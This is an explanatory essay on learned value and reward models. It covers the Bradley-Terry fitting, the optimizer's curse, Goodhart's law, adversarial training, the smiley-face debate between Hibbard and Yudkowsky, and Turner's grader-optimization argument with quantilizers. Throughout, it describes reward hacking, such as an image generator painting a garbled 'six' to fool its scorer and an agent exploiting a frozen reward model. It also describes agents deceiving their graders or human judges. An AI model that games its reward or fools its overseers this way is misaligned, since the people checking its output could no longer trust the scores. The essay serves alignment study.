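# World states that a learned model of human values rates highly although they are bad

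## What a learned value model is and how a bad state comes to score well

A learned value model is software that takes a description of an actual or possible situation and returns a number for how good it is. People judge examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its numbers agree with those judgments, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The situation described is called a world state, and it can be a possible future, a board position or the result of a plan. In experiments with language models, a written response stands in for a world state. Engineers call the value model a reward model when they use it to train a language model or some other AI agent.

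Engineers train the value model on data from people because most of what people want from a machine is hard to define. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts games, which come with a score, with jobs like answering emails or running a business, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. A person can often recognise a good result without being able to specify or produce it.

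The model's score for a state can differ from the ground truth, which is whether the state is good by a standard that does not depend on the model. Some bad states score very well. They may be so rare among ordinary examples that no test ever finds one, but a system that searches for high-scoring states is much more likely to find them.

### From verdicts to a number

People are poor at assigning numerical rewards directly, and many find it easier to compare options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and an answer took three to five seconds on average. Contractors could also call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers left out the pairs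 that contractors could not compare. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it is unclear how to write a reward for that movement by hand.

A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the comparisons into scores. Write r(A) for the score of A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

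For a clip, r is the sum of the scores of its moments. The probability depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Training starts with a network whose scores are more or less arbitrary and computes a penalty for each comparison in the data. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the person chose. If the formula gave A a probability of 95%, the penalty is about 0.05 if the person chose A and about 3 if they chose B. The procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty.

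Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A high score therefore means only "better than the other things people compared", not necessarily "good". The penalty also covers only the pairs that somebody compared. The data don't determine the score of a state unlike any in those pairs (an out-of-distribution state), so its score depends on how the network extrapolates. Leike and colleagues point out that modern networks typically extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward of an extreme input can tend towards plus or minus infinity.

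### What the score is for

Reward models are most commonly used to train a policy, the system that chooses actions or writes outputs. The policy tries things out, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, people compared clips of the policy's new behaviour while this training ran, and the system refitted the reward model to the growing set of answers.

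Best-of-n selection is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n outputs, the value model scores each one, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

An agent plans by using its own model of the world to predict the outcomes of actions that it has not taken and may never take, and the value model scores those outcomes. Leike and colleagues see a safety benefit here, because the agent can discover a disaster in its plan before it happens. The benefit depends on the scores being right for states that the agent has never visited. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay in an introductory series on AI alignment, describes a simple version for a chatbot, in which one component proposes a text, another predicts how the user will respond, and a critic (a learned value model) scores the result. The chatbot sends the text if the score is high; otherwise the first component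 tries to find a better one.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high score. It rises with more training steps, a larger n or a deeper look ahead. A model that is accurate on a random sample of states can be badly wrong about the states this process selects.

### Model error and judge error

Suppose a letting agency trains a value model on the verdicts of people who have viewed flats. Viewers liked large kitchens, and the model has picked this up. Someone then uses it to rank every floor plan an architect's software can generate, and the top plan is one enormous kitchen with no bedroom. Any viewer would turn it down at the door. This is model error: the model scores a state highly, but the judge would call it bad. (The judge is the person or procedure whose verdicts supply the training labels.)

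Suppose a landlord paints over a damp wall the day before a flat is viewed. The viewers like the flat, so a model that has learned what viewers like gives it a high score. The viewers would have called the flat bad if they had read a surveyor's report. This is judge error, in which the model exactly reproduces a mistaken human judgment.

A correct label repairs model error because the judge already knows the right answer. If a viewer labels the plan without a bedroom "bad" and the model is retrained with that label, the plan's score should fall. But viewers label the damp flat "good", so the training penalty does not treat its high score as an error, and labels from another hundred viewers will only reinforce that score. The repair has to change the judge, for instance by sending the surveyor along with the viewer.

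Random slips tend to cancel over many comparisons, so they are a lesser problem than errors most people make in the same direction, such as being fooled by fresh paint on a damp wall. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people misjudge or misclick at a steady rate even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of an answer never rises above 95%, and one odd answer cannot distort the fit very much.

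*What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that training will favour a model that reproduces the judge's mistakes. Its example is a chatbot that represents both what is true and what the user believes. If the critic at first marks down texts that the chatbot represents as false, it predicts human feedback fairly well, because users punish the falsehoods they notice. But when a user misses a falsehood, the critic predicts a low reward, the user gives a high one, and training weakens the pattern. A critic that marks down whatever the user will *disbelieve* avoids these errors and seems about as simple to learn, so training favours it. This argument is about a toy system and has not been tested by experiment, and the essay notes that current language models, which start out from human text, do not work like this. Even outside this toy system, though, if the labels contain predictable mistakes, a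 model that predicts the mistakes fits the labels better than one that doesn't. A thought experiment about a guarded diamond explores how far a capable system could take this.

### Searching for errors and labelling them

If correct labels repair a model's errors, the obvious plan is to search for those errors and collect labels for them. This is adversarial training, which is familiar from work on image classifiers.

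An adversarial example is an input found or built to make a model give a wrong output. The standard way to build one for images uses the same calculus as training. Training computes which way to adjust each of the network's parameters to reduce the error, and adjusts them that way. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes which way to adjust each pixel to increase the error. Changes too small for a person to notice can make the classifier name the wrong object with high confidence.

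Defences against this have only partly worked. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) cites a leading defence of the time that could guarantee correct answers on 77.8% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, if the attacker's changes were very small. When the changes were three times as large, but still invisible to people, the guarantee covered 54.6%. On unaltered pictures, the best classifier was right 91% of the time.

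A reward model is a network of the same general kind, and Leike and colleagues name its weakness to adversarial inputs as one possible way for an agent to earn reward it should not get. They add that this attack is harder because the agent usually cannot feed arbitrary pixels to its reward model and has to bring about, through its own actions, a situation that the model overrates.

The loop of adversarial training has three steps:

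1. Search for states that the model gets wrong, above all bad states with high scores.
2. Have a judge label them.
3. Add the labels to the data, retrain, and start again, since the new model will have errors of its own.

The searcher can be a person, a gradient calculation or another trained agent. Leike and colleagues suggest training agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, much as companies hire red teams to attack their own computer systems, and having the user review what they find. They warn that even if this works, it may need more labels than anyone can afford. The set-up of Christiano and colleagues was a mild version of the loop. The policy did the searching by drifting towards whatever scored well. People kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour, which kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues also tried a cleverer search, in which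 they trained several reward models and sent people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this made the results worse.

Labelling a slightly altered image takes almost no work. A picture of a cat with invisible changes is still a picture of a cat, so it keeps its old label. But somebody has to judge each high-scoring world state on its merits, because altering one figure in the description of a medical treatment can turn a good outcome into a fatal one. The high-scoring states that matter most may also be very different from any that people have labelled.

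The method therefore needs a searcher that finds the model's errors and a judge who labels them correctly. Errors the searcher misses stay in the model until a stronger search finds them, and any the judge mislabels add wrong answers to the data. FAR.AI describes both dangers for a policy in training, where exploiting the reward model is in effect part of the training objective. The policy may exploit the model faster than people can send corrections, or it may learn to trick those people.

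### How rare errors come to dominate a search

Even a model with no systematic error will overrate the states it ranks highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved this for decision analysis in general. If you have imperfect estimates of the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, you should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first if its value was overestimated.

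Suppose a state's score is its true value plus an error, and both follow the standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The highest-scoring of 100 states then has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected true value of about 1.8. On average, half of that score is error, because true value and error vary equally. The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend would halve every score here. This removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice, since the state with the highest score still has the highest expected true value. Searching more states also still helps, as the highest-scoring of 10,000 has an expected true value of 2.7. If all errors are of this kind, the optimiser's curse makes people too optimistic about a choice that is still good.

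Now suppose one state in 10,000 has a true value of −5 but a score of 10. The table gives the expected true value of the top-scoring state.

| States searched | No flawed states | One in 10,000 flawed | One in 100,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −2.2 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

A search of 100 states will almost certainly miss the flawed ones, and the result is hardly worse than before. A search of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and the search will pick it because it outscores every ordinary state. The −2.2 is thus an average of two outcomes, a good state worth about 2.7 and a disaster worth −5. In a search of a million, the disaster is practically certain. Meanwhile the winning score has climbed from about 3.5 to 10, so anyone who watches only the score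 sees steady improvement. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar result in Atari games, where an agent's score from a frozen reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply.

The last column shows the effect of a very successful round of adversarial training. It removes nine tenths of the flawed states, but the collapse still happens when the search is about ten times larger. How much that delay helps depends on how much stronger searches become. If one flawed state in ten is a judge error, further rounds with the same judge will never extend the delay beyond tenfold, however good the searcher is.

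The numbers, including the rate of one in 10,000 and the true value of −5, are illustrative rather than measured, and real flawed states will not all share one score. Real flawed states may also be harder to tell apart from good ones. In this example, an ordinary state would hardly ever score above 8 in a million tries, so anyone who knew the distribution could discard every state that scored 10.

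### Goodhart's law

This sort of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four mechanisms and illustrates them with height as a measure of basketball ability. In the regressional kind, selecting for the measure also selects for noise; a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″. In the causal kind, someone changes one thing to affect another that is correlated with it but not caused by it, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the extremal kind, the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds at very high values of the measure; the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In the adversarial kind, an agent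 with other goals exploits the measure, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

Extremal and adversarial effects matter most for learned value models. Regressional effects are the optimiser's curse, which on its own leaves the highest scorer as the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace extremal effects to two sources. The model may be too simple, so that its approximation holds in the familiar region and fails outside it, or the world may work differently where the measure is extreme. They also note that an adversarial agent can do damage by producing extremal effects. One of their cases closely resembles reward-model training: a regulator gives an agent an incentive tied to the measure, and the agent's own selection pushes the measure to where it fails. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is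 too broad to be a very useful category, and it is debatable whether a policy in training counts as an agent with its own goals. But the broad category is useful here because it includes deceiving the person who records the measure, as when someone lies about their height. A policy that earns its reward from human verdicts can likewise drift towards whatever fools the judge or the model.

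## Generated faces and whether a learned concept survives being maximised

Years before anyone trained a language model with a reward model, two writers argued over whether a learned model of human values would remain reliable under a powerful search. The dispute began with a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), which rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. Hibbard wanted to give machines something like love for all humans instead.

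He proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its values. Human happiness would reinforce that machine's behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and treat those predictions as values. The recogniser is a learned value model, and the intelligent machine searches for futures that score well on it.

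Hibbard warned against reducing the values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. That future would score well even if the recogniser classified every face correctly.

### Tiny smiling faces

In a draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would respond the same way to a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence that used the network as its values might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* quotes the passage and objects that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network.

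Hibbard's main answer was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any person. He argued that since people can easily tell a molecular picture from a happy human being, the recogniser could too. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had only given examples of primitive systems failing and had not demonstrated a general problem.

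In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky tries to show the general problem by counting possible concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" classifies each picture as a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining concepts, and no feasible number of labelled pictures would leave anywhere near just one. A training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits a concept that includes molecular smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them. Which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

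The count alone doesn't show that a network will learn the wrong concept, because it applies equally to the concept "cat", and networks recognise cats in new photographs very well. Their inductive bias evidently suits ordinary pictures. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that success in training gives no statistical guarantee for pictures from a new context. He illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about an army network that seemed to detect hidden tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

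He also argues that "smile" has a less natural boundary than Hibbard assumed. Hibbard excludes molecular faces because he doesn't want a machine to make more of them, but someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. The boundary depends on what the person wants the concept for, and photographs of smiling people contain little information about that purpose.

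Yudkowsky thinks the machine would fail even if Hibbard had a recogniser that agreed with him about every human smile. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. A more accurate recogniser would fix the molecular faces, which are a model error that any judge would spot. It would not fix the forced smiles if the judge who labelled the examples saw only faces, because that judge would call those people happy too.

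Hibbard revised the plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would refine the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that resemble programmers agreeing.

### Why the highest score may lie at an extreme

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later gave a geometrical version of the objection. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a space of outcomes whose three axes are the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in a small region where the objects are people about two metres tall, whose lives matter. Training a recogniser on that region does not teach it to take account of size or moral worth, because neither varies there. But a machine can make the most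 objects if each one is small and needs few resources, so the search moves towards vast numbers of animatronic figures with no moral worth.

Soares compares this to the theorem that a linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the space of possibilities. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a neural network, because the network's score is not linear and may peak in the middle of the space. It is more relevant far from the training data, where networks tend to extrapolate linearly, as Leike and colleagues noted.

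People who hear the objection often want to patch the goal, first by requiring real humans so that the machine can't build animatronics, then by banning drugs so that it can't drug the humans. Soares replies that the machine would still maximise the same count and would use the nearest method that nobody had banned, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. He reports that in 2012 Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in his proposal.

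Labels could help if the training set included the right ones. Soares finds it entirely plausible that its builders would forget to include an animatronic figure labelled "worthless", because the answer is too obvious. He would like the system to notice which differences its training data doesn't settle and ask about them. But it might ask about unimportant differences first. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether brains matter long after its programmers have lost interest. Adversarial training has to solve the same problem, because the searcher must pick out the few unlabelled differences that are worth a judge's time.

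### Faces that keep their noses

By 2022 image generators had become very good, which gave the optimists a new argument. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed weak points in the case that AI threatens human survival, including Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that if a description of what people want leaves out a single component, such as their dislike of boredom, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated for ever.

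Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this shows only what happens when a component is missing altogether. You could call human faces fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but a network that learns faces from photographs doesn't leave out the nose. Grace printed eight pictures, not selected for quality, from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist. Almost none of the site's faces have anything blatantly wrong with them, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She suggests that someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but few people now propose to write values down this way.

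Grace adds that a learned value model doesn't have to be perfect. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different conclusions after reflecting in different ways, so some distance from your own values is no worse than what you should expect without AI. More training data should shrink that distance, and she says she cannot describe a value system that is close enough to a human one to result from such training but would still be disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that develops its own goals and pretends to have the intended ones.

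The generated faces are good evidence against the fear that learning from examples will drop an essential component, but much weaker evidence about a value model's rare mistakes. If a portrait website produces one face of green goo in 10,000, only one visitor in 10,000 sees it, whereas a search can find the one bad state in 10,000 that a value model scores very highly and choose it every time.

### Drawing a typical face and searching for the highest score

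Soares made the same distinction when someone on Twitter asked him about Grace's essay. He agreed that a network can work out what a face is, but said the image it rated most face-like would not look very human. He offered this as one objection among many. Readers then argued about it at length in the essay's comments.

The portrait website used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. One commenter thought that asking for the most face-like picture was confused. It could mean the generator's most probable picture, but that is an ordinary human face, which you get by setting all the random numbers to zero, the middle of their range. It could also mean the picture that a discriminator or classifier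 scores highest, but nobody uses these systems that way.

A critic of Grace's analogy replied that a value model is useful because someone will use it to search for high scores. If you want to write an excellent essay, you need a measure of quality that still works when you look for the essay that scores highest on it. Knowing the most probable essay, which for a language model may be a single word, doesn't help. A network can produce convincing typical faces without having such a measure. A face generator should be compared to a program that produces typical futures, but Grace's conclusion was about a program that scores them.

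This seems right as far as the analogy goes, and one of Grace's defenders more or less accepted it. The defender read Grace as claiming only that learned models don't leave out anything important, not that they withstand an adversary. Soares's claim about the most face-like image remained a prediction in this exchange. Another commenter, who had not tried the experiment, expected such an image to look at least as strange as the output of DeepDream, a program that changes a picture to increase a network's response to it. The invisible changes that make classifiers misname objects do show that a search can find pictures whose real content doesn't match what a network confidently detects. One reader suspected that a picture optimised for the face-detecting circuits of a human brain would look unearthly as well.

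### Keeping a search close to what is typical

Grace's most persistent defender had a better argument, based on diffusion models, the leading image generators of 2022. These models learn to remove noise from pictures, then create new pictures by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps. They can combine what they have learned about typical pictures with a score for how well a picture matches what the user wants. The defender saw no reason why a planner couldn't do the same, using a model of realistic futures instead of the picture model and a value model to supply the score.

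Classifier guidance is one way to combine the two. At each step, a separate classifier takes the half-finished picture and computes which small changes to the pixels would make "face" a more probable label. The program makes some of those changes and then goes on removing noise, which pulls the picture back towards what ordinary pictures look like. Write p(x) for how probable a picture x is according to the unguided generator, and c(x) for the probability that the classifier gives to "face". Guidance then produces pictures roughly in proportion to

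p(x) × c(x)^s

where s is the strength of the guidance. At s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and the program draws typical pictures from among those that are faces. Larger values of s give more weight to the score.

To see what the first factor does, suppose the classifier gives ordinary faces 0.9 and some strange non-faces 0.999. Suppose also that the unguided generator produces those non-faces a billion times less often than ordinary faces.

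| Guidance strength s | Factor by which the score favours strange pictures | Strange pictures compared with ordinary faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 to 900 million |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1 to 350 million |
| 100 | 34,000 | 1 to 29,000 |
| 200 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1 |
| 300 | 40 trillion | 40,000 to 1 |

The classifier's mistake makes no practical difference when guidance is mild, but it determines the result when guidance is strong enough. Someone making pictures can look at the output and reduce the guidance if it is ugly, but someone carrying out a plan may see what is wrong with it only afterwards. The defender acknowledged a similar pattern in planners built from diffusion models, where putting more weight on the score produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

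The critic compared guidance to a common way of training language models, in which engineers reward a policy but subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from the original's. The comparison holds mathematically, because the ideal result of that training has probabilities proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of c(x), this is the guidance formula with s equal to 1/β.

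The critic agreed that staying close to typical examples prevents nightmarish pictures, but thought the same restriction would sacrifice too much in planning. Faces are common in the photographs a generator learns from, so typical pictures include plenty of good faces. But the critic argued that most good futures would seem very strange to people today, so a planner that avoids strange futures would avoid most good ones too. As a test, the critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces, then using a classifier to guide it towards faces, and predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get. Because no planner can predict results perfectly, the critic also expected the restriction to apply in practice to plans, ruling out any that differ too much from what people have done before.

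The defender replied that a planner can be retrained on its own plans so that it treats new things as normal, and that humans have little trouble planning for unusual futures. Retraining would widen the range of plans but weaken the protection. If the value model overrates the new plans, retraining makes them typical, and p(x) no longer counts against them. The value model would need fresh labels as the plans changed. The critic's case also has a gap, because an ordinary plan can have an extraordinary result. A laboratory can discover a revolutionary drug through a series of routine trials.

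### An image generator trained against a learned score

The commenters were mostly making predictions, but researchers have now run experiments of this kind. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) started with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They treated the removal of noise as a series of actions and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring pictures more likely. This training changes the generator itself, unlike guidance, which steers each picture separately.

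One of the scores came from a model trained on about 176,000 human ratings of how attractive pictures were. Training an image generator to raise this score made its pictures of animals more artistic, and they still looked like animals. Moderately optimising a learned score can therefore do what people want.

In another experiment, the researchers asked an image generator for pictures of a given number of animals and scored them with a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures in words. Instead of producing the right number of animals, the generator learned to paint writing that loosely resembled the requested number, such as a garbled "six", and the vision-language model gave these pictures high scores because of the writing. This is model error, because anyone who counted the animals would have marked the pictures as wrong.

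The failure occurred even though the generator began with an excellent model of ordinary pictures and the vision-language model could describe them competently. A better scoring model might not fail in the same way or after the same amount of training. But Black and colleagues knew of no general method for preventing this kind of over-optimisation, and the result supports the critic's claim that skill with typical examples doesn't guarantee that a model's scores will stay reliable when a search maximises them.

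### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

Matthew Barnett moved the argument from faces to values. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), he claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could judge how good an outcome was about as well as most people can. He read earlier work from MIRI as saying that an explicit function with that ability would be hard to produce. If so, he argued, a difficult part of the problem had turned out easier than expected. He did not claim that MIRI had thought AI would never understand human values, or that GPT-4's judgments were enough to make AI safe.

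Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. Human wishes are complicated, so engineers have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, and that is the hard part. An AI can predict people's judgments accurately without wanting what people want. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked what difference GPT-4 made, since an AI system could always have asked a human.

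Readers of Grace's essay had already disagreed about what the older texts meant. Some recalled spending years explaining that an AI would know what people value and simply not care. Others cited *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", because no training data could fully convey the boundary of a category like "good". On this reading, the AI would pursue the wrong thing because nobody had managed to teach it the right one. The passage supports this reading, and a commenter from the first group conceded that the emphasis might have changed between 2008 and 2013.

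The evidence now favours Grace and Barnett on whether a machine can learn the concept. Current language models readily explain why a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be worthless, although nobody had to label such an example for them. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which conveys far more about what people want than Hibbard's recordings of faces and voices would have.

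Good answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence that a language model's judgments would hold up under a search for states it rates highly. The vision-language model in the animal experiment also answered ordinary questions well. Language models do partly answer Bensinger's question, because they are much cheaper than people and can label far more of the states that adversarial training finds. But a search can also test millions of states on the model, and may find mistakes that no person would make.

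Getting a system to act on the concept is a separate problem that depends on the design. In Hibbard's plan the engineers make the recogniser the machine's values, so the danger lies in what the recogniser overrates. When engineers train a policy with a reward model, the policy's aims are whatever the training happens to produce. A central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that present methods don't let engineers choose what an AI ends up wanting. GPT-4's answers can't settle whether they are right, since a system with other aims could give the same answers. It would be more relevant to see what a system does when a bad action would earn it a higher score than a good one. The defender who doubted that Grace had claimed robustness also doubted that safety requires it. Whether it does depends on whether a capable agent has to search for whatever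 its own values rate highest.

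## The two children and whether an agent must search for the highest score

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable agent need not search for whatever its values rate highest. He agreed with the pessimists in the dispute over generated faces that no learned value model would remain reliable under a powerful search for high scores. But he wanted engineers to build agents that never run such a search, rather than look for a value model that could withstand one.

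### One boy wants good marks and the other wants to work

In his first essay on this, written with Garrett Baker, Turner imagines a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She can make him want to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him want to work hard and behave well. Turner calls the boy evaluation-child in the first case and value-child in the second.

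Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to evaluate plans. The model predicts each plan's consequences, scores the plan for hard work and for behaviour, and adds the two scores. He carries out the plan with the highest total. Value-child also considers plans, but he drops any he expects to involve slacking off.

At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child finds that plans which keep him near the gym teacher get slightly better marks, because his mother has a crush on the teacher, so he works a little less and spends a little more time near the gym. When he is much cleverer, he works out in detail how his model of his mother marks plans. If he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million, where it used to return 8 or 9. Eventually he can write an argument so persuasive that the model gives top marks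 to any plan containing it.

The gym teacher's effect is a judge error, because the real mother makes the same mistake. The scribbles are a model error if they raise the rating given by the boy's model of her but not the rating she would give herself.

Turner calls evaluation-child's way of thinking *grader optimization*. A grader is anything that scores plans, such as a learned value model, a panel of experts or a formula. An agent is a grader-optimizer if its main or only goal is a high grade. You aren't a grader-optimizer if you think of five things to do with your brother today and pick the one that sounds most fun. You would be if your only goal in life were to find the plan you would rate most fun, whether or not it turned out to be fun.

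An agent can aim for high grades even if the grader doesn't exist physically, so this problem differs from an agent breaking into the computer where its rewards are stored. Turner also distinguishes it from training with rewards, which changes an agent but needn't make it want rewards or high grades. His argument is therefore of limited use against exploits that training produces. The image generator that painted the word "six" instead of six animals didn't need to want a high score, because training reinforced whatever its scoring model rated highly.

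### Three ways to count diamonds

Human values are complicated, so Turner switches to the easy-sounding goal of making many diamonds. He considers three graders and a plan that would fool each one.

- Very capable people think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce in the next century, then write down a number. Some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking, so that they stop early and write down a huge number.
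- A computer predicts the state of the world in 100 years, and a simple formula counts the diamond crystals. The winning plan might make diamonds that exist only briefly around the date of the count, or exploit a mistake in the prediction or the formula.
- The computer has a human-like concept of a diamond, and the grade is how strongly the predicted future activates it. The winning plan makes objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do.

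The first of the graders fails because of judge error, and the third because of model error. Turner expects the same problem with simple goals such as petting dogs, planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. He reasons that if simple goals are no safer than human values, the difficulty comes from the agent's design, and alignment may be easier for an agent built differently.

He has the same objection to an agent that examines every possible plan and picks the one it rates highest. Each additional plan is another chance for the agent to mistake a bad plan for a good one, even though it can ignore any plan it recognizes as bad.

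Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally capable agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. He accepted that a grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 to a single harmless plan and 0 to everything else, but such a grader is useless if you want the agent to think of something you couldn't have specified yourself. A critic pointed out that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the particular agent it grades can't exploit its mistakes.

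### Improving the grader or weakening the search

The critic's point suggests making the grader smarter whenever the agent gets smarter, so that the grader always stays ahead, as repeated adversarial training is meant to do. The hope is that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner replies that judging is no longer easier when the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to deceive it. His reply shows that the fact that judging is usually easier isn't enough to keep the grader ahead, but it doesn't show that a grader with more time, more information or access to the agent's reasoning would be deceived.

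A satisficer keeps the same grader but searches less hard, accepting any plan that scores above a threshold. Turner worries that a random plan above a high threshold might still be terrible. A plan is a long series of actions, and a trick that takes only a few of them leaves the rest free to vary, so far more plans contain a short trick than a long one. If building a hostile AI that fools the grader takes fewer actions than making the diamonds, most plans above the threshold might involve building that AI.

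In the earlier example of scored states, a satisficer's chance of choosing a disaster depends heavily on its threshold. Ordinary states had an average score of 0, and one state in 10,000 was a disaster that scored 10. A satisficer that chooses at random among states scoring above 3 gets a disaster 0.6% of the time. This rises to 33% with a threshold of 5 and 90% with a threshold of 6. Someone who doesn't know how common the disasters are can't tell which threshold is safe.

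Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful version in 2016, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, which says how likely each plan would be if nobody were optimising. This could be the distribution of plans that people would normally suggest. A quantilizer with fraction q ranks the plans by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of those at random in proportion to γ. Apart from ties at the boundary, its probability of choosing plan a is

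Q(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

The bound holds for every such harm, including those nobody has thought of, no matter how wrong the scores are. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

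Here is what a quantilizer does with the same scored states, where a disaster has a true value of −5.

| Fraction q | Most that any expected cost can grow | Chance of a disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1% | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 100% | −5.0 |

The disasters outscore everything else, so their probability grows by the full factor the bound allows. A moderate q still gets most of the benefit of searching. But a 1% chance of disaster may be far too high if the disaster is the end of civilisation, and using a larger q to lower that chance would give up much of the benefit.

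Turner asks where the base distribution would come from. If every possible plan is equally likely, there may be no q for which the chosen plans mostly make diamonds. Plans that people would suggest are a safer base, but a quantilizer then rarely does better than the best few per cent of human suggestions. The guarantee also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately, because the factors of 1/q multiply. With q at 1%, three steps can make a harmful combination up to a million times as likely.

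### How value-child is supposed to avoid the problem

Turner makes his own proposal in a follow-up essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. He defines a value as an influence on decisions, which he also calls a shard. Valuing candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as one that makes getting candy a goal when the person is hungry and candy is within reach. If you deleted a few of these rules, the person would still like candy. On this view, an agent's values direct its search for plans, and nothing inside the agent searches for the plan that would make the candy rules fire as strongly as possible.

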